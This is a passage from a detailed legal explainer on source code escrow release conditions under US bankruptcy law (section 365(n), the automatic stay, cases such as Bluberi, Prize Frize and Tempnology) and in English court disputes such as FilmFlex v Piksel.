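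The trustee must also not interfere with the customer's contractual rights, including any right to obtain the material "from another entity", such as an escrow agent. The Senate committee expected the trustee's role to be "essentially ministerial". But the customer still has only the rights the contract gives. If the escrow agreement allows the vendor ten business days to object, section 365(n) does not remove that period, and the trustee may use it on the vendor's behalf. An objection with no basis might count as interference, but the customer would have to persuade a judge of that.

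### Before the trustee decides

A trustee may take a long time to decide whether to assume or reject an executory contract. In a chapter 7 liquidation, the contract counts as rejected if the trustee does not assume it within 60 days, unless the court extends the time. In a chapter 11 reorganisation, the trustee can wait until the court confirms a plan, though the customer may ask the court to set an earlier deadline. Without a rule for this period, a trustee could block the customer by postponing the decision.

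Under paragraph (4), until the trustee rejects the contract, the trustee must respond to a customer's written request by either performing the contract or providing the intellectual property that the trustee holds, as far as the contract allows. The trustee must also not interfere with the customer's right to get the material from someone else. Raymond warns that some trustees may read the paragraph as a choice between performing and not interfering. He points out that the word "and" before the duty not to interfere makes that duty apply whether the trustee performs or provides the intellectual property.

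The Senate committee said that this paragraph applies when the trustee fails to perform. Neither the House committee's summary nor the statutory text includes that limit. If the trustee is fixing bugs on time and the customer still asks the escrow agent for the code, the text supports the customer, provided the contract gives it a right to the code. Raymond doubts, however, that Congress meant to burden a vendor that is meeting its obligations.

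Paragraph (4) applies "unless and until the trustee rejects" the contract, so read literally it still applies after the trustee assumes (keeps) the contract. But before assuming it, the trustee must cure most existing defaults, or promise to do so promptly, and give adequate assurance of future performance. A customer whose vendor is still performing has little need for the code and will probably have trouble persuading a court that it has a right to it.

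### When the condition is the bankruptcy itself

Section 365(e)(1) was already in the Code when Congress added section 365(n). It prevents any right or obligation under an executory contract from being terminated or modified after the filing "solely because of a provision" that depends on one of three things:

- the company's insolvency or financial condition
- the bankruptcy filing
- the appointment of a trustee, or of a custodian before the filing

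Many release conditions fall within this list, even if they never mention bankruptcy. A minimum cash balance and a going-concern test, for example, both depend on the vendor's financial condition. The House and Senate reports on the 1978 Bankruptcy Code explained that such clauses often hamper a company's recovery by taking away contracts it needs.

The trustee's argument begins with the wording of section 365(e). The customer had no access to the source code before the petition and claims it afterwards only because of a clause about the petition, which looks like a modification of the parties' rights. The section's exceptions do not include escrow. Congress could have added an escrow exception in 1988 but did not, and the Senate committee said the bill was not meant to address broader matters under section 365.

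The trustee can also rely on section 365(n) itself, under which the customer keeps its rights as they existed immediately before the bankruptcy case began, when the release condition had not yet occurred.

The customer can reply that it has the same conditional right it had before the filing, because the event has happened but nobody has modified the contract. The Senate committee expected the Act to protect rights that depend on future events, such as a licence that starts only when the US drug regulator approves a product. It said the bill deliberately omitted wording from the rule for real estate leases that would have excluded such a licence. The customer can also argue that the duty not to interfere should prevail over the general ban because it is newer and more specific.

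The customer's best argument rests on the purpose of the ban. The Senate's report on the 1978 Code said that bankruptcy clauses were inapplicable during the case "for the purposes of disposition of the executory contract", so that the trustee could make use of a valuable contract. A trustee who has rejected the licence has no contract left to save. But the trustee still has a reason to oppose release, because, as Conley and Bryan noted, source code in other hands lowers the price that the estate can get for the program.

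In the Senate committee's example, the release depended on the licensor's inability or unwillingness to supply the product. The committee did not discuss an escrow that opens because of the bankruptcy filing alone, so its example gives customers less support than they might like.

Lawyers have long disagreed about this. A treatise by L. J. Kutten, which Raymond quotes, says that bankruptcy clauses in escrow agreements were void "until the passage" of the 1988 Act, implying that the Act revived them. Raymond found no clear basis for that in the Act's text. Writing in 2007, he also found no court decision on the conflict. He thought Congress's intent favoured release after a rejection, and that the customer's position was weaker while the trustee was still deciding and weakest after an assumption.

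The condition is therefore least secure while the vendor is still trying to reorganise, when the customer most needs it. A customer that wants the code during that period must win the argument about section 365(e)(1). Once the trustee has rejected the licence, the customer can instead rely on an ordinary release condition for material breach, because rejection counts as a breach of the contract under section 365(g).

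A financial condition is more useful before the vendor files for bankruptcy, because section 365(e)(1) applies only after the case has begun. The customer has to get the code before the filing to avoid that section. But even an uncontested request takes about three weeks, and a vendor that knows it is about to file may object to gain time. Conley and Bryan also warned that a trustee may be able to reclaim code that the vendor transferred shortly before the filing.

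### The automatic stay

The automatic stay applies even when a release condition is valid. If the deposit belongs to the estate, a customer or escrow agent that moves it without the court's permission risks being held in contempt, and the trustee may try to undo the release under section 549.

Whether the deposit belongs to the estate depends on how much interest the vendor still has in it. Conley and Bryan looked to cases about money held in escrow. In *In re Newcomb* (1984), a man who had lost a lawsuit to the federal government put the money in escrow while he appealed. He lost the appeal and then filed for bankruptcy, and his trustee tried to recover the money. The Eighth Circuit held that he had, in "real substance", given up the money when he created the escrow, so the government could have it.

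A bankruptcy court in Pennsylvania had reached the opposite result in 1981. A developer had set up an escrow to guarantee construction work for a township, then filed for bankruptcy before finishing it. The court treated the township as one more creditor trying to collect a debt. Conley and Bryan thought the cases differed because the government's claim was certain, while the township's was open to dispute.

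A source code deposit resembles the developer's money more than the government's. The vendor still owns the copyright, sells copies to others, and gets the deposit back if the escrow ends. The customer receives it only after an event that may not happen. The trustee is therefore likely to argue that the deposit, or at least the information in it, belongs to the estate.

Section 365(n) forbids the trustee to interfere, which gives the customer a strong reason to ask the court to allow the release. But it doesn't mention the stay or let the customer proceed without the court's permission. In 1987 another federal appeals court held that even a customer with a valid reason to end its contract had to ask for relief from the stay first.

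The customer can ask the judge to lift the stay on the ground that its interest lacks adequate protection. In Conley and Bryan's account of the rules, the stay ended if the court held no hearing within 30 days of the request, and the judge could lift it without hearing the other side if the delay would cause irreparable harm. A broken payroll system might meet that test, but wanting to hold the source code as a precaution probably would not.

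The Senate committee also said that the duty not to interfere does not protect the customer from the trustee's avoiding powers, which are the powers under sections 544 to 549 to undo certain transfers of the company's property. A customer is in a better position if it obtains a court order before the release than if it has to defend the release afterwards.

### Selling the licence to another company

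A trustee may assume the licence and assign it to a buyer, who becomes the customer's new vendor. The trustee must first cure most existing defaults and show that the buyer can perform the contract. Under section 365(f)(3), a clause that changes a party's rights because of the assignment has no effect when the trustee makes the assignment.

Many escrow agreements include this kind of clause. The agreement on Contracts Finder, for example, allows release if the vendor sells its rights and the buyer does not promptly take over the escrow or offer an equivalent. If a trustee in a US bankruptcy made the sale, the trustee could argue that section 365(f)(3) prevents the release. The customer might answer that its claim comes from the buyer's failure to provide an escrow, a separate event from the sale. That argument is plausible, but the condition would still depend on an assignment.

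The customer also has little power to stop the assignment. Section 365(c) lets a party object if other law excuses it from dealing with a substitute, but Raymond concludes that this protects owners of patents and copyrights from unwanted licensees and gives licensees no similar protection. He adds that the trustee's cure of old defaults may remove the customer's other grounds for release. A court might also reverse a completed release.

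Separately, a trustee may try to sell the program itself free of existing licences. The customer's best protection against an assignment is a release condition based on the new vendor's performance. If the buyer stops repairing the software, the customer's claim depends on that failure, whoever owns the program.

### Granting the licence in advance

Obtaining the source code is of little use if the customer has no right to change it. Under US copyright law, the right to make a modified version belongs to the copyright owner. A licence that covers only running the object code does not grant that right, and many escrow agreements limit the released code to uses that the original licence already allows.

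A contract can give that permission in two ways:

1. "On release, the vendor will grant the customer a licence to modify the source code."
2. "The vendor grants the customer a licence to modify the source code, which the customer may use only after release."

The difference hardly matters while the vendor is solvent. In bankruptcy, the first version leaves the customer with a promise that the vendor will do something later. If the trustee rejects the contract, the trustee can refuse to keep that promise, because section 365(n) lets a customer compel performance only of an exclusivity term. The customer might then hold the code without permission to change it.

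Under the second version, often called a present grant, the vendor has already given the licence. The licence is one of the customer's rights as they existed immediately before the case, and the trustee only has to tolerate its use. A trustee could object that the customer was not yet allowed to use the licence when the case was filed. The Senate committee's example of a licence that waits for a regulator's approval is a good answer.

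A present grant defines what the customer may do with the code, but it doesn't restore a release condition that section 365(e)(1) makes ineffective. If the vendor's bankruptcy filing is the only release condition, the customer has a licence but may not be able to get the code.

A licence is also better for the vendor than a transfer of ownership. A customer that already owned the deposited copy could argue that the copy had never been part of the bankruptcy estate, but Conley and Bryan warned that giving up title to copies is inconsistent with keeping the code as a trade secret. The present grant of a licence gives the customer a right that predates the bankruptcy, while the vendor keeps its title and its trade secret.

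### One bankruptcy under three conditions

Suppose a vendor files for reorganisation under chapter 11 on 1 March 2027, when its payroll software is running normally. On 8 March a customer finds that the program is miscalculating overtime and reports the fault. The contract gives the vendor 30 days to repair it, but the vendor misses the 7 April deadline. On 15 June the court approves the vendor's request to reject the licence.

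The table compares three release conditions for a case in which the customer sends its request the day after the condition is met, the agent takes the full five business days to notify the vendor, and the vendor does not object within the ten business days allowed.

| Release condition | Met on | Release without an objection |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor files for bankruptcy | 1 March | 23 March |
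| The vendor fails to repair a serious fault within 30 days | 8 April | 30 April |
| The trustee rejects the licence | 15 June | 9 July |

The filing condition looks best because the customer could have the code two weeks after finding the fault, but the trustee will probably object and cite section 365(e)(1). The agent will then hold the deposit until the dispute ends, and the customer will have to win on a legal question that Raymond could not find settled anywhere. The customer's position improves after the rejection on 15 June, but by then it will have had the fault for 99 days.

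Section 365(e)(1) should not apply to the repair condition, because its ban concerns clauses that depend on the vendor's financial condition, and this one depends on a repair. That should hold even if, as the trustee might argue, the vendor missed the deadline only because it had run out of money.

On 9 April the customer would send the agent its request and write to the trustee under section 365(n)(4), asking for either a repair or the code. It would also ask the court to lift the stay. If the trustee fixes the fault, the customer may lose its claim to the code but will have a working payroll system. If not, the customer could have the code in May, after a hearing. It would receive the version that existed on 1 March and have to find and fix the error itself.

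The rejection condition is the easiest to defend. Raymond notes that rejection is not on the list in section 365(e)(1), and the customer can prove rejection with a court order. The customer would choose to keep its rights under section 365(n)(1), go on paying royalties, and send the written request that paragraph (3) requires. The disadvantage is that the trustee largely controls the date of rejection. If the vendor had filed for liquidation under chapter 7 instead, the licence would have counted as rejected after 60 days, on 30 April, unless the trustee assumed it or the court allowed more time. In a reorganisation, a customer with only this condition might wait a year or more while nobody repairs the software, and its main remedy would be to ask the court to set the trustee a deadline.

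## How US bankruptcy courts have ruled

Timothy Barnes, a bankruptcy judge in Chicago, refused a licensee's request for escrowed source code under section 365(n). His opinion, *In re Bluberi Gaming Technologies, Inc* (2016), bears directly on release conditions in a vendor's bankruptcy. The better-known decisions concern a contract for computer equipment, a French fry machine, a lease of land and a trademark licence, and apply to escrow only by analogy. Lawyers have sometimes read more into them than the courts decided.

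### A customer asks for the code

Bluberi, a Quebec company, developed gaming machines, mostly for casinos in the United States. In January 2012 it gave AGS a "perpetual, fully paid-up license" to the gaming software that AGS was already operating. Bluberi maintained the software under a separate service contract, which was due to expire on 16 July 2016. By then Bluberi was in insolvency proceedings in Canada and had filed in Chicago under chapter 15, which lets a US court support a foreign insolvency case.

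AGS wanted the source code so it could prepare to replace Bluberi as servicer. AGS had signed two documents that set different terms for access to it.

| | Definitive Agreement | Indemnity Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 9 January 2012 | 29 January 2012 |
| Purpose, in the judge's reading | Rights between Bluberi and AGS | Duties of BMM, the escrow agent |
| When AGS may have the code during the licence | Bluberi has not performed and has given no "agreeable explanation" | "At any time", within one business day of notice |
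| Limits on use | Repairs only, by the employees needed for them, with no copies kept | None in the access clause |

AGS sent its demand to BMM under the Indemnity Agreement, and Bluberi told BMM to refuse. BMM's lawyer wrote that AGS appeared to be entitled to the code under that agreement, and that it was not BMM's job to consider the other agreement. BMM still kept the deposit until the court ruled, and Barnes approved of BMM's caution.

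AGS relied on paragraph (4) of section 365(n), which bars a trustee who has not yet rejected a licence from interfering with the customer's contractual right to the intellectual property. Barnes held that the paragraph gives a customer no rights beyond those in its contract. In his view, the Definitive Agreement determined AGS's rights against Bluberi. AGS had admitted that it did not meet that agreement's conditions for access, and nothing in the Indemnity Agreement showed a clear intent to change them. Barnes added that the result would be the same if he read the two documents as one contract, because the specific terms would prevail over the general one.

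AGS lost because the narrower terms were in its contract with the vendor. Those terms covered a failure by Bluberi to make a repair but not the ordinary end of the service contract, which AGS was facing. FilmFlex and Piksel also went to court, in England, over a mismatch between two documents. The AGS case also shows that a short release period does little to speed up release once the vendor objects. The Indemnity Agreement allowed one business day, but AGS waited 74 days after filing its motion to learn that it could not have the code.

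Two of Barnes's asides should worry escrow customers, although neither a bankruptcy court's rulings nor its asides bind other judges. He pointed out that paragraph (4) provides no remedy if the trustee disobeys it. He could rely on a separate power to protect creditors in a chapter 15 case, but a customer in an ordinary bankruptcy might have to invoke section 105, the court's general power to issue orders that carry out the Code. He was not sure that this would be enough.

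Barnes also doubted that AGS's licence was executory, since AGS had already paid for it in full and it had no end date. A federal appeals court had held in 2010 that a perpetual, exclusive, royalty-free licence was not executory. Neither side raised the point, so Barnes assumed section 365(n) applied. If the licence had not been executory, Bluberi could not have rejected it, but AGS would also have lost the section's ban on interference with its escrow rights.

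### Whether a filing alone can open the escrow

AGS did not base its claim to the code on Bluberi's insolvency, so Barnes did not have to decide whether a bankruptcy filing can be a valid release condition. Raymond found no case on that question in 2007, and in 2016 Barnes found no published decision interpreting paragraph (4). The Supreme Court's 2019 decision on rejection did not answer the question either. The question therefore still appears to be open in late 2026, although a judge may have settled it for one vendor in an unpublished order.

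The closest authority is a case about ending a contract. Codex, a maker of communications equipment, signed a four-year, $12.5 million agreement to buy minimum quantities of hardware and software from Computer Communications every quarter. On 6 November 1980, two days after the companies signed an amended agreement, Computer Communications filed for reorganisation. On 30 December Codex ended the contract under a clause that made bankruptcy a default. After Computer Communications sued, Codex also invoked a clause that let it stop buying at any time by giving notice. If Computer Communications responded by ending the agreement, Codex would owe it between $100,000 and $400,000.

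The bankruptcy court held that section 365(e)(1) made the bankruptcy clause unenforceable and that the automatic stay barred Codex from using either clause without the court's permission. It awarded Computer Communications $4.75 million, plus $250,000 in punitive damages that the district court later removed. Tang (1987), writing for the Ninth Circuit in *In Re Computer Communications, Inc*, upheld the $4.75 million based on the stay alone. Codex had argued that its contract fell within an exception to section 365(e)(1) for contracts in which the law excuses one side from dealing with a substitute. Tang did not decide whether the exception covered the contract, because the stay applied either way.

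Practitioners have cited this decision as proof that bankruptcy clauses are void, and Raymond reads it the same way. The bankruptcy court did say they were void, but the appeals court did not need to decide that question, so the decision is stronger authority on the stay than on release conditions.

Tang read the estate's property broadly enough to include the vendor's rights under a contract, so the stay covered those rights. Codex had a clause that it could use without giving any reason, yet it paid nearly twelve times the most it could have owed under that clause. An escrow customer with a valid release condition, such as a missed repair, could therefore owe damages if it collected the code without first asking the judge.

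Later courts have ruled similarly on the stay. Nielsen (1995), in *In Re Redpath Computer Services, Inc*, held that a licensee's termination of a bankrupt computer company's services was void. The Justice Department's *Civil Resource Manual 61. Executory Contracts Bankruptcy* treats Tang's remarks on contracts that a trustee cannot take over as dicta, comments that were not necessary to the decision. It contrasts them with a 1988 Third Circuit ruling that a court must lift the stay when a federal statute bars the transfer of a government contract. Even in that ruling, the court assumed that the government would ask it first.

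*Pennsylvania District Court Applies Hypothetical Test in Determining That Patent License Agreement* (Jones Day, 2026) describes a case in which a software licensor first asked the bankruptcy court to lift the stay so that it could end its bankrupt licensee's licence. The court refused, and the district court upheld the refusal in August 2025, but the licensor avoided the kind of damages that Codex had to pay.

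Courts also remain reluctant to enforce rules that strip a company of its rights because it has filed for bankruptcy. Under a California law, a general partner automatically loses its management rights when it goes bankrupt, and limited partners had removed and replaced a bankrupt general partner. The Ninth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel (2026) held in June 2026 that the law conflicted with section 541(c)(1)(B) of the Bankruptcy Code, which keeps such rights in the bankruptcy estate, and that the removal was void.

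In each of these cases the non-bankrupt side tried to end something that the bankrupt company had, such as a sales contract or a management role. A release from escrow leaves the vendor with its copyright and its own copy of the code, so a customer could argue that a release condition is different from a termination clause. Section 365(e)(1) also bans modification, which gives the trustee the better argument on the wording of the statute, but the decisions do not settle the question.

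Some practitioners have been more optimistic. Philip Warden warned customers in 1986 that the stay could block a release. After section 365(n) became law, Westermeier and Warden (2010) suggested that obtaining escrowed source code "may be an exception" to the stay, citing paragraph (3) of that section. This is an inference from the paragraph's ban on interference. The paragraph does not mention the stay, so a customer that relied on the suggestion would take the same risk as Codex.

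Bankruptcy clauses remain common even though courts are unlikely to enforce them. *Bankruptcy and Insolvency Issues* (Contreras, 2022), a chapter of a licensing textbook, gives several explanations from bankruptcy experts. Lawyers may copy the clauses out of a habit that predates the present Code. The clauses may be valid in other countries, or become valid if US law changes. The experts add that the ban may not cover less formal signs of insolvency. That seems wrong once the vendor has filed, because section 365(e)(1) also covers the vendor's "financial condition".

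### The price of keeping the licence

Congress wrote section 365(n) to protect licensees, but in the first two reported cases, *EI International* (decided by an Idaho bankruptcy court in 1991) and *Prize Frize*, the bankrupt licensor invoked it. Each licensor used it to make the licensee choose between giving up the licence and keeping it on the section's terms, which include paying all the royalties. Patrick Law, whose 1994 article Raymond discusses, believed these were the only two decisions at the time. He thought companies would be less willing to sign licences if they might have to make this choice when it did not suit them.

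Prize Frize owned the technology for a French fry vending machine. On 6 March 1991 it granted Encino Business Management an exclusive licence in return for a $1.25 million fee and a percentage of Encino's sales. Encino owed $300,000 of the fee within ten days and the rest at $50,000 a month. Prize Frize filed for bankruptcy six days after granting the licence. In September Encino stopped paying the monthly fee. It said that a design defect had forced the machines out of service, and that the contract allowed it to suspend payment for 180 days.

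Prize Frize asked the court to approve its rejection of the licence agreement and to make Encino choose whether to keep the licence. The bankruptcy court ruled that if Encino kept it, Encino had to pay $350,000 in arrears within seven days and the remaining $400,000 at $50,000 a month. Encino also had to give up any right to deduct what Prize Frize owed it.

Encino appealed on the wording of the contract, which called the percentages "royalty payments" and the $1.25 million "license fees". Section 365(n) requires a licensee to pay only royalties. The Ninth Circuit held in 1994 that payments for the use of intellectual property are royalties whatever the contract calls them. It reasoned that Congress let the licensee keep its rights on the condition that it pay for them, and that the parties could not change this by calling the payments something else.

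Encino also pointed out that rejection had freed Prize Frize from its own duties, including defending the technology against infringement claims and honoring its promise that the machine's design was free of material defects. The judges accepted that part of the fee might have been payment for those duties rather than a royalty, but they said it was too late to raise the argument because Encino had not made it in the lower courts.

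Under *Prize Frize*, therefore, a software customer can still argue that the maintenance share of a single fee is not a royalty, but it has to do so at the first hearing. The decision also means that a customer may have to pay in full for a program that does not work, because after a rejection it must keep its licence to keep its escrow rights. Customers like AGS, which paid for the licence at the start, avoid this cost, but it is uncertain whether their licences are executory.

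### Selling the software free of the licence

A trustee who wants to be rid of a licence may try to sell the program rather than reject the licence. Section 363(f) allows the sale of estate property free of other people's interests under certain conditions. A sale is not a rejection, so it does not itself trigger the choice that section 365(n) gives customers.

The Seventh Circuit considered a similar problem in *Precision Industries v. Qualitech Steel* (2003). Precision leased land from Qualitech, which went bankrupt and sold the land without rejecting the lease. Section 365(h) lets a tenant stay if a bankrupt landlord rejects the lease, but the court held that this section applies only to rejection and does not limit sales, so the sale had ended Precision's right to the land. The court added that section 363(e) lets tenants ask the judge to block a sale or attach conditions that protect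 their interest. Precision had not objected to the sale.

Benjamin Halasz, a lawyer whose article Raymond cites, warned that the same reasoning might apply to software, because sections 365(n) and 365(h) are similar and Congress had modelled one on the other. In another lease case, *In re Haskell* (2005), a Massachusetts bankruptcy court refused to follow the Seventh Circuit, saying that such a sale would let the landlord dispossess its tenant indirectly when it could not do so directly.

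Both decisions concern land, which two parties usually cannot occupy at once. Raymond points out that a buyer can own software while existing customers go on using it. A court could therefore allow the sale and still respect the customers' rights under section 365(n), at least if the licences are not exclusive. He predicted in 2007 that courts were unlikely to let a sale end licences, and that Congress would almost certainly step in if they did. A customer facing a sale today should check what courts in its own circuit have decided about licences since then.

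After *Qualitech*, a software customer should object before the sale. It can ask for an order that the buyer takes the program subject to the licence and the escrow agreement, though the buyer is likely to resist. In Bluberi's case, the Canadian court had approved a sale of nearly all the company's assets to Callidus, its largest creditor, but the sale had not closed when Callidus filed its own objection to AGS's request for the source code.

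Powin, an Oregon company that supplied battery storage systems and their software, filed for bankruptcy in June 2025. According to Law360, the judge approved the $54 million sale of its assets on 6 August, after Powin spent most of the day negotiating over its customers' objections. pv magazine USA's *FlexGen completes Powin acquisition, expands its battery fleet* (2025) reports that the buyer, FlexGen, acquired all of Powin's intellectual property, including its software, and hired former Powin employees to keep customers' systems running. A customer whose new vendor employs the old engineers has much less need of the source code, and no court has to decide whether the sale ended its rights.

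### Rejection as a breach

Tempnology licensed Mission Product Holdings to use its trademarks when distributing certain clothing and accessories. Tempnology then filed for reorganisation and rejected the contract. Congress had left trademarks out of the Bankruptcy Code's definition of intellectual property, so Mission could not rely on section 365(n) to keep using them. The bankruptcy court held that rejection had ended Mission's trademark rights. An appellate panel disagreed, but the First Circuit reinstated the bankruptcy court's decision.

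The Supreme Court ruled for Mission in 2019, with one justice dissenting. Under ordinary contract law, when a licensor breaches a license, the licensee can sue for damages and keep using what it licensed. The Court held that rejection in bankruptcy has the same effect, so a bankrupt licensor can stop performing but cannot "rescind the license already conveyed".

This is the most useful decision for a licensee whose licensed material may fall outside section 365(n). If a court decided that AI model weights were not intellectual property under the Code, a licence to use them should still survive rejection. The licensee might even be able to make deductions from its royalties, because the duty to pay them in full comes from section 365(n).

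Escrow rights are harder to fit into the Court's reasoning, because Mission kept a permission it already had, while an escrow beneficiary wants to receive something it has never held. The beneficiary can argue that the vendor gave it a conditional right when the parties signed, and that the agent, who is not bankrupt, still has to honour that right. A trustee could reply that the vendor had conveyed nothing before the release condition occurred. The Court did not address such a case or consider section 365(e)(1). Its decision therefore does not help a customer whose only release condition is the bankruptcy filing, though it does help one that can rely on a material breach.

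Section 365(n) may also give less protection when a technology licence is not the central purpose of a commercial agreement, according to the law firm Cooley's *A Reminder Of The Limits Of Section 365(n) Protection*, which discusses a New Hampshire bankruptcy decision. A weight escrow inside a broad cooperation agreement could raise the same problem if a US company were the depositor.

### Why there are so few rulings

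Cooley says that even ordinary section 365(n) cases are uncommon. Escrow cases are rarer still, partly because the agent can hold the code once the vendor objects, and the dispute then reaches a judge only if the customer is willing to pay to litigate. AGS alone filed more than 1,000 pages over one request. In *In re Kemeta, LLC*, Judge Sontchi of the Delaware bankruptcy court needed a two-day evidentiary hearing in March 2012 on a licensee's motion to make a trustee comply with section 365(n).

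Delay also reduces what the customer can win. Heather Meeker, a licensing lawyer whose guide Contreras reprints, writes that source code is of little use a year after a bug appears and maintenance ends. A customer with a broken payroll system will probably have replaced it by then. If the vendor is still performing, the customer may have suffered no loss, and if a buyer takes over, the customer may prefer to negotiate with the buyer.

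When the vendor is liquidating, there may be nobody with a reason to object to the release of its source code. Meeker says that nearly all escrow agreements make a chapter 7 filing a release condition and that vendors seldom argue about it. A trustee who cannot sell the program has little to gain from keeping the code secret, so some releases may go through, without a court judgment, under clauses that would fail if anyone challenged them.

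Careful drafting keeps other disputes out of court. VITA's *Bankruptcy of supplier*, part of the state of Virginia's procurement guidance, advises buyers to describe the escrow agreement as supplementary to the licence and to use release conditions such as the end of the vendor's business. A customer whose vendor has closed can then prove that condition without citing the bankruptcy filing.

There are also fewer escrows to dispute. Meeker wrote in 2018 that they had once been ubiquitous in software licensing but had become much rarer, because customers can find substitutes more easily and many engineers doubt that a deposit would be usable. When a dispute does reach a judge, the parties may not contest the question that matters to later customers. Barnes mentions *Particle Drilling*, an unpublished 2009 Texas decision that AGS had cited as authority on paragraph (4). The judge in that case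 accepted what the licensee said because nobody opposed it.

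## Court disputes when the vendor is solvent

When a solvent vendor refuses to release its source code, the customer needs a court or an arbitrator to decide what the contract means, and often needs the code before that decision. The customer doesn't have to deal with a bankruptcy trustee or an automatic stay. Most of the few published judgments on such disputes come from English courts.

*FilmFlex v Piksel* is the only one of the recent English cases in which an escrow agent held the code. In the others, customers claimed the code directly from the vendor, under clauses about termination, takeover of development or support. These cases still matter for escrow because the agent keeps the deposit once a vendor sends contrary instructions, and a customer that cannot wait for the dispute procedure has to ask a judge for the kind of order these customers sought. All of these judgments come from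 single High Court judges, and an appeal court can overturn them.

### The test for an order before trial

English judges decide whether to grant an interim injunction, an order made before trial, by following *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975). The judge first asks whether there is a serious question to be tried. If there is, the judge normally still refuses the order if money could compensate the customer for waiting and the vendor could pay it. Otherwise, the judge considers whether the vendor would be adequately protected by the customer's cross-undertaking in damages, a required promise to pay for any damage the order causes if it turns out to be wrong. When money might not repair the harm on either side, the judge weighs the two risks, a step known as the balance of convenience.

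A customer who wants the code handed over must meet a stricter test, because the order compels the vendor to act. The leading statement of that test comes from a software dispute, *Nottingham Building Society v Eurodynamics Systems*, in which Mr Justice Chadwick ordered delivery. He asked which choice carried the smaller risk of injustice if it later proved wrong. A judge may look for a "high degree of assurance" that the customer will win at trial, since a strong case makes a mistaken order less likely. Without that assurance, a judge can still order delivery if refusing would clearly carry the greater risk of injustice.

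### FilmFlex asks for the code early

FilmFlex's application came before Barling on 12 December 2014, at a hearing listed for two hours. FilmFlex wanted its new developer, Aditi, to spend about three weeks judging whether Piksel's code could support the sale of films, and then to begin work while the companies waited for a full hearing early in 2015. It did not ask to receive the code itself. Piksel thought a proper review would take much longer. To save time, both sides agreed to treat FilmFlex's case as arguable, so the outcome depended on the harm each would suffer.

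FilmFlex's own solicitors had made it difficult to argue that money could not compensate their client. In September they had written to Piksel claiming $2.5 million for a replacement system, $600,000 for moving customers to it, and more than £2 million in lost profit over five years. They said other losses were hard to estimate. Barling answered that courts often value a lost contract, or the loss of a chance to win one. Piksel's audited accounts showed net current assets of more than £22 million, so it could pay. That would normally have been enough to refuse the order.

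The harm to Piksel was harder to quantify. Barling accepted, at least for an interim hearing, Piksel's complaint that Aditi could not "unlearn" what it read. If a direct competitor acquired Piksel's know-how, nobody could tell how the competitor later used it, so no court could police that use or calculate the loss. FilmFlex's barrister said the code held nothing of value and that his client saw no reason to pay for the same work twice. Barling remarked that the lengths FilmFlex had gone to for the code were some sign of its value.

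The safeguards offered were weak. In a letter the day before the hearing, Aditi said it would "strive to adopt industry best practices" in keeping the code secure, would use it only as FilmFlex instructed, and would return or destroy it as far as technically practicable. Piksel objected that the letter bound nobody. Nor could Piksel enforce Aditi's confidentiality agreement, because it was not a party to that agreement. Stricter promises, given to the court, would have dealt better with the risk of copying, but they could not have removed what Aditi's engineers remembered of the code.

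Barling also thought that FilmFlex had probably exaggerated the urgency. Its first witness statement emphasized a presentation it wanted to make at a consumer electronics show in Las Vegas in January 2015, and mentioned Virgin Media's request almost as an afterthought. By the hearing, FilmFlex no longer relied on the show and relied on Virgin's request instead. But its witness believed that Virgin would accept delivery by the end of June, and FilmFlex gave no estimate of how long the work would take. In any case, it could not make Virgin a firm promise until a court had decided whether it was entitled to the code.

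Barling therefore refused the order. He was willing to hear argument about the part of the code that Piksel had written for FilmFlex after 24 June 2011, which FilmFlex undisputedly owned. A week later he ordered an early trial of the contract question. FilmFlex won that trial, which meant that for about ten weeks the refusal had kept it from code it was entitled to.

Barling's reasoning is also relevant to demand release, where the vendor has to go to court. The vendor would be asking the judge to forbid a disclosure, which judges do more readily than they compel one. The difficulty of undoing disclosure would then support the vendor's application. An English court might well halt a demand release if the vendor applied in time, though the vendor would need enough money to back its cross-undertaking.

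### Two lists of release events

The trial took place on 17 and 18 February 2015, and the High Court (2015) decided for FilmFlex on 24 February. FilmFlex relied mainly on clause 9.10.5 of the services agreement, which entitled it to the code if it appointed someone else to work on the platform. Piksel did not dispute that FilmFlex had appointed Aditi on 17 November 2014. Because the agreement allowed this appointment and made it a release condition, FilmFlex did not have to prove any failure by Piksel.

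The companies disputed whether that condition still applied, because the standard form they later signed with NCC, the escrow agent, did not contain it.

| Event | Services agreement, clause 9.10 | NCC's escrow form, clause 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Insolvency | Piksel's insolvency | Winding up, administration, receivership or a compromise with creditors |
| Breach by Piksel | Any material or persistent breach | Material breach of the duty to keep the software up to date |
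| New owner | Change of control of Piksel | Piksel assigns its rights and the new owner does not adopt the escrow agreement |
| Piksel gives up the business | Not listed | Listed, including the part of the business that relates to the software |
| End of a contract | Either company ends the services agreement, or NCC ends the escrow | Not listed |
| FilmFlex appoints another contractor | Listed | Not listed |

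Piksel argued that clause 9.10 only recorded what the parties meant to put in a future escrow agreement. It said they then signed an agreement with different terms, and that the later agreement should prevail.

Mrs Justice Rose held that the two clauses dealt with different relationships. Clause 6 listed the events that allowed FilmFlex to demand the code from NCC on its own, and FilmFlex accepted that none had occurred. Clause 9.10 set out Piksel's duty to FilmFlex, which was to join it in instructing NCC to release the code. NCC had to follow a joint instruction even if the reason for release was not listed in NCC's own form.

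The history of the documents supported her reading. Both companies had NCC's form while they negotiated the services agreement, and the form's release events already had their final wording. They later exchanged emails about changes to the form, but there was no evidence that they had ever discussed the release events. On Piksel's reading, FilmFlex would have given up most of its negotiated rights without discussing them. It could still have hired another contractor but could not have given that contractor the code.

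Rose added that if the two lists did conflict, she would prefer the negotiated one. She relied on Lord Bingham's statement, in a House of Lords shipping case, that terms the parties chose for themselves deserve more weight than pre-printed ones. Parts of NCC's form did not fit these parties. For example, Piksel had to promise that it owned everything in the deposit, although FilmFlex owned the newer part.

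If the emails had shown the companies bargaining over clause 6, Piksel's argument about the later document would have been much stronger. Preferring specific terms does not always help customers. In Chicago, Judge Barnes also preferred the more specific of two agreements between AGS and Bluberi, and the specific terms favoured the vendor.

FilmFlex won even though the lists didn't match, but it had to sue Piksel to get an instruction that matching lists would have made unnecessary. A solvent vendor that obeys court orders will give the instruction, but a customer whose vendor has stopped answering letters needs the release event to be on the escrow agent's own list.

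### Access to the code and the right to change it

Rose also accepted FilmFlex's two other arguments. Clause 9.11 of the services agreement gave FilmFlex "access to the Source Code" on request for as long as the agreement lasted. Piksel said this allowed FilmFlex only to inspect the copy at NCC, perhaps to check that it was current. Rose thought it would be strange for an escrow agent to have to let a customer's engineers onto its premises or servers whenever they asked.

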